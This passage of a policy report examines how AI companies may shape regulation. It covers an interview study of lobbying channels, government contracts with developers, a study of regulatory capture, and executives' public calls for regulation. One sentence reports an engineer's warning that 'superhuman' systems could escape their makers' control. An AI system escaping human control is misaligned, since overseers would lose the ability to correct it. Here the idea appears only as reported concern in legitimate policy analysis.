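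In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about these motives for their study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. One interviewee thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors would have to match them while the large companies faced no extra cost. Another doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation against competitors. Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none.

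### The government as a customer

Federal contracts give officials another interest in the developers' success. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied both on AI safety standards and on government spending, specifically Defense Department purchasing and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

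A contract can make an ordinary agency favour an early launch, as the government did in the release example. If officials have planned a new system around a model, a two-month safety delay also delays that system. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had also struck deals with Silicon Valley firms that tied the economy more closely to the companies' success (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

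As a customer, the government also has influence that it lacks as an overseer. Officials could use it to promote safety, for instance by buying only models that CAISI had tested and whose developers had fixed the serious problems. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials used it to demand that the company remove two restrictions. Government purchases from a company are therefore not evidence that the government shares the company's safety goals.

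### What the interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to try to learn what happens in lobbying meetings, which lobbying disclosures do not describe. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

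Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, asked whether anything was missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers separately classified the anonymised transcripts, and the other two settled any disagreements. The channels that came up most often were:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example the experts gave |
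|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an AI arms race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding researchers who also need the companies' computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts on it |
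| Influence through the media | 7 | |

Several of these channels could operate in the meetings that Alm recommended. A former congressional staffer said companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", where they know more than officials. Another expert thought voluntary commitments "essentially" set the agenda for later regulation. If that is right, the accord's four layers of control may become the starting point for any future law. The paper adds that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

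Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count doesn't measure how much it shapes AI policy. The researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. Leaving out company employees probably made the interviews franker, but it also excluded the people who know best what the companies intend.

The study is also dated. In early 2024, only four interviewees thought donations were an important channel, and a fifth expected them to become important, which they did. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues also warned against concluding that it had, and said that officials need some of the industry's expertise.

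Birhane, Angius and colleagues took a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and conduct that broke the law or relied on contentious readings of it. Companies and officials often justified these by saying that regulation stifles innovation or by appealing to the national interest. The researchers consider the problem an emergency. Their count shows that such methods are widespread, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

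### Former insiders and the public

In September 2026, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for regulation and warned that their own models could be dangerous, the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told its reporter that the companies appeared to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

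Former evaluators are well placed to say whether a developer gave them enough time or withheld a model. They are less well placed to judge why a chief executive gave a speech, so their testimony on that deserves about as much weight as any other informed opinion.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to humanity's existence diverts attention from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war, and is more comfortable for the industry. Her criticism suggests that the companies and the government could agree at the public's expense, because both might prefer to discuss a future catastrophe rather than the surveillance or weapons that the companies sell and the government uses. But Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over those two uses, so the criticism does not fit every developer equally well.

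The companies answered that their actions matched their words. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI representatives also said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. The training pause is the best evidence of the three because it slowed OpenAI down.

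Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned that month and called in a post for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Leaving a company that is about to sell shares can be expensive, so his resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people inside the companies disagree about the danger. According to the Associated Press, the companies used his post to highlight their own safety work.

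Smaller companies were less worried. KQED reported that founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October welcomed Trump's call for the industry to police itself. Unlike the largest developers, many of them had never asked for regulation, so their public position matched their interests.

Public opinion put pressure on the AI industry in 2026, but much of it concerned data centres. In a March Pew Research Center survey cited by Fortune, about a third of Americans said data centres did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. Voters who object to higher electricity bills may have no view on whether OpenAI should choose its own auditor. Even a poll on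 that question would measure public trust in the company, which may not match how careful the company is.
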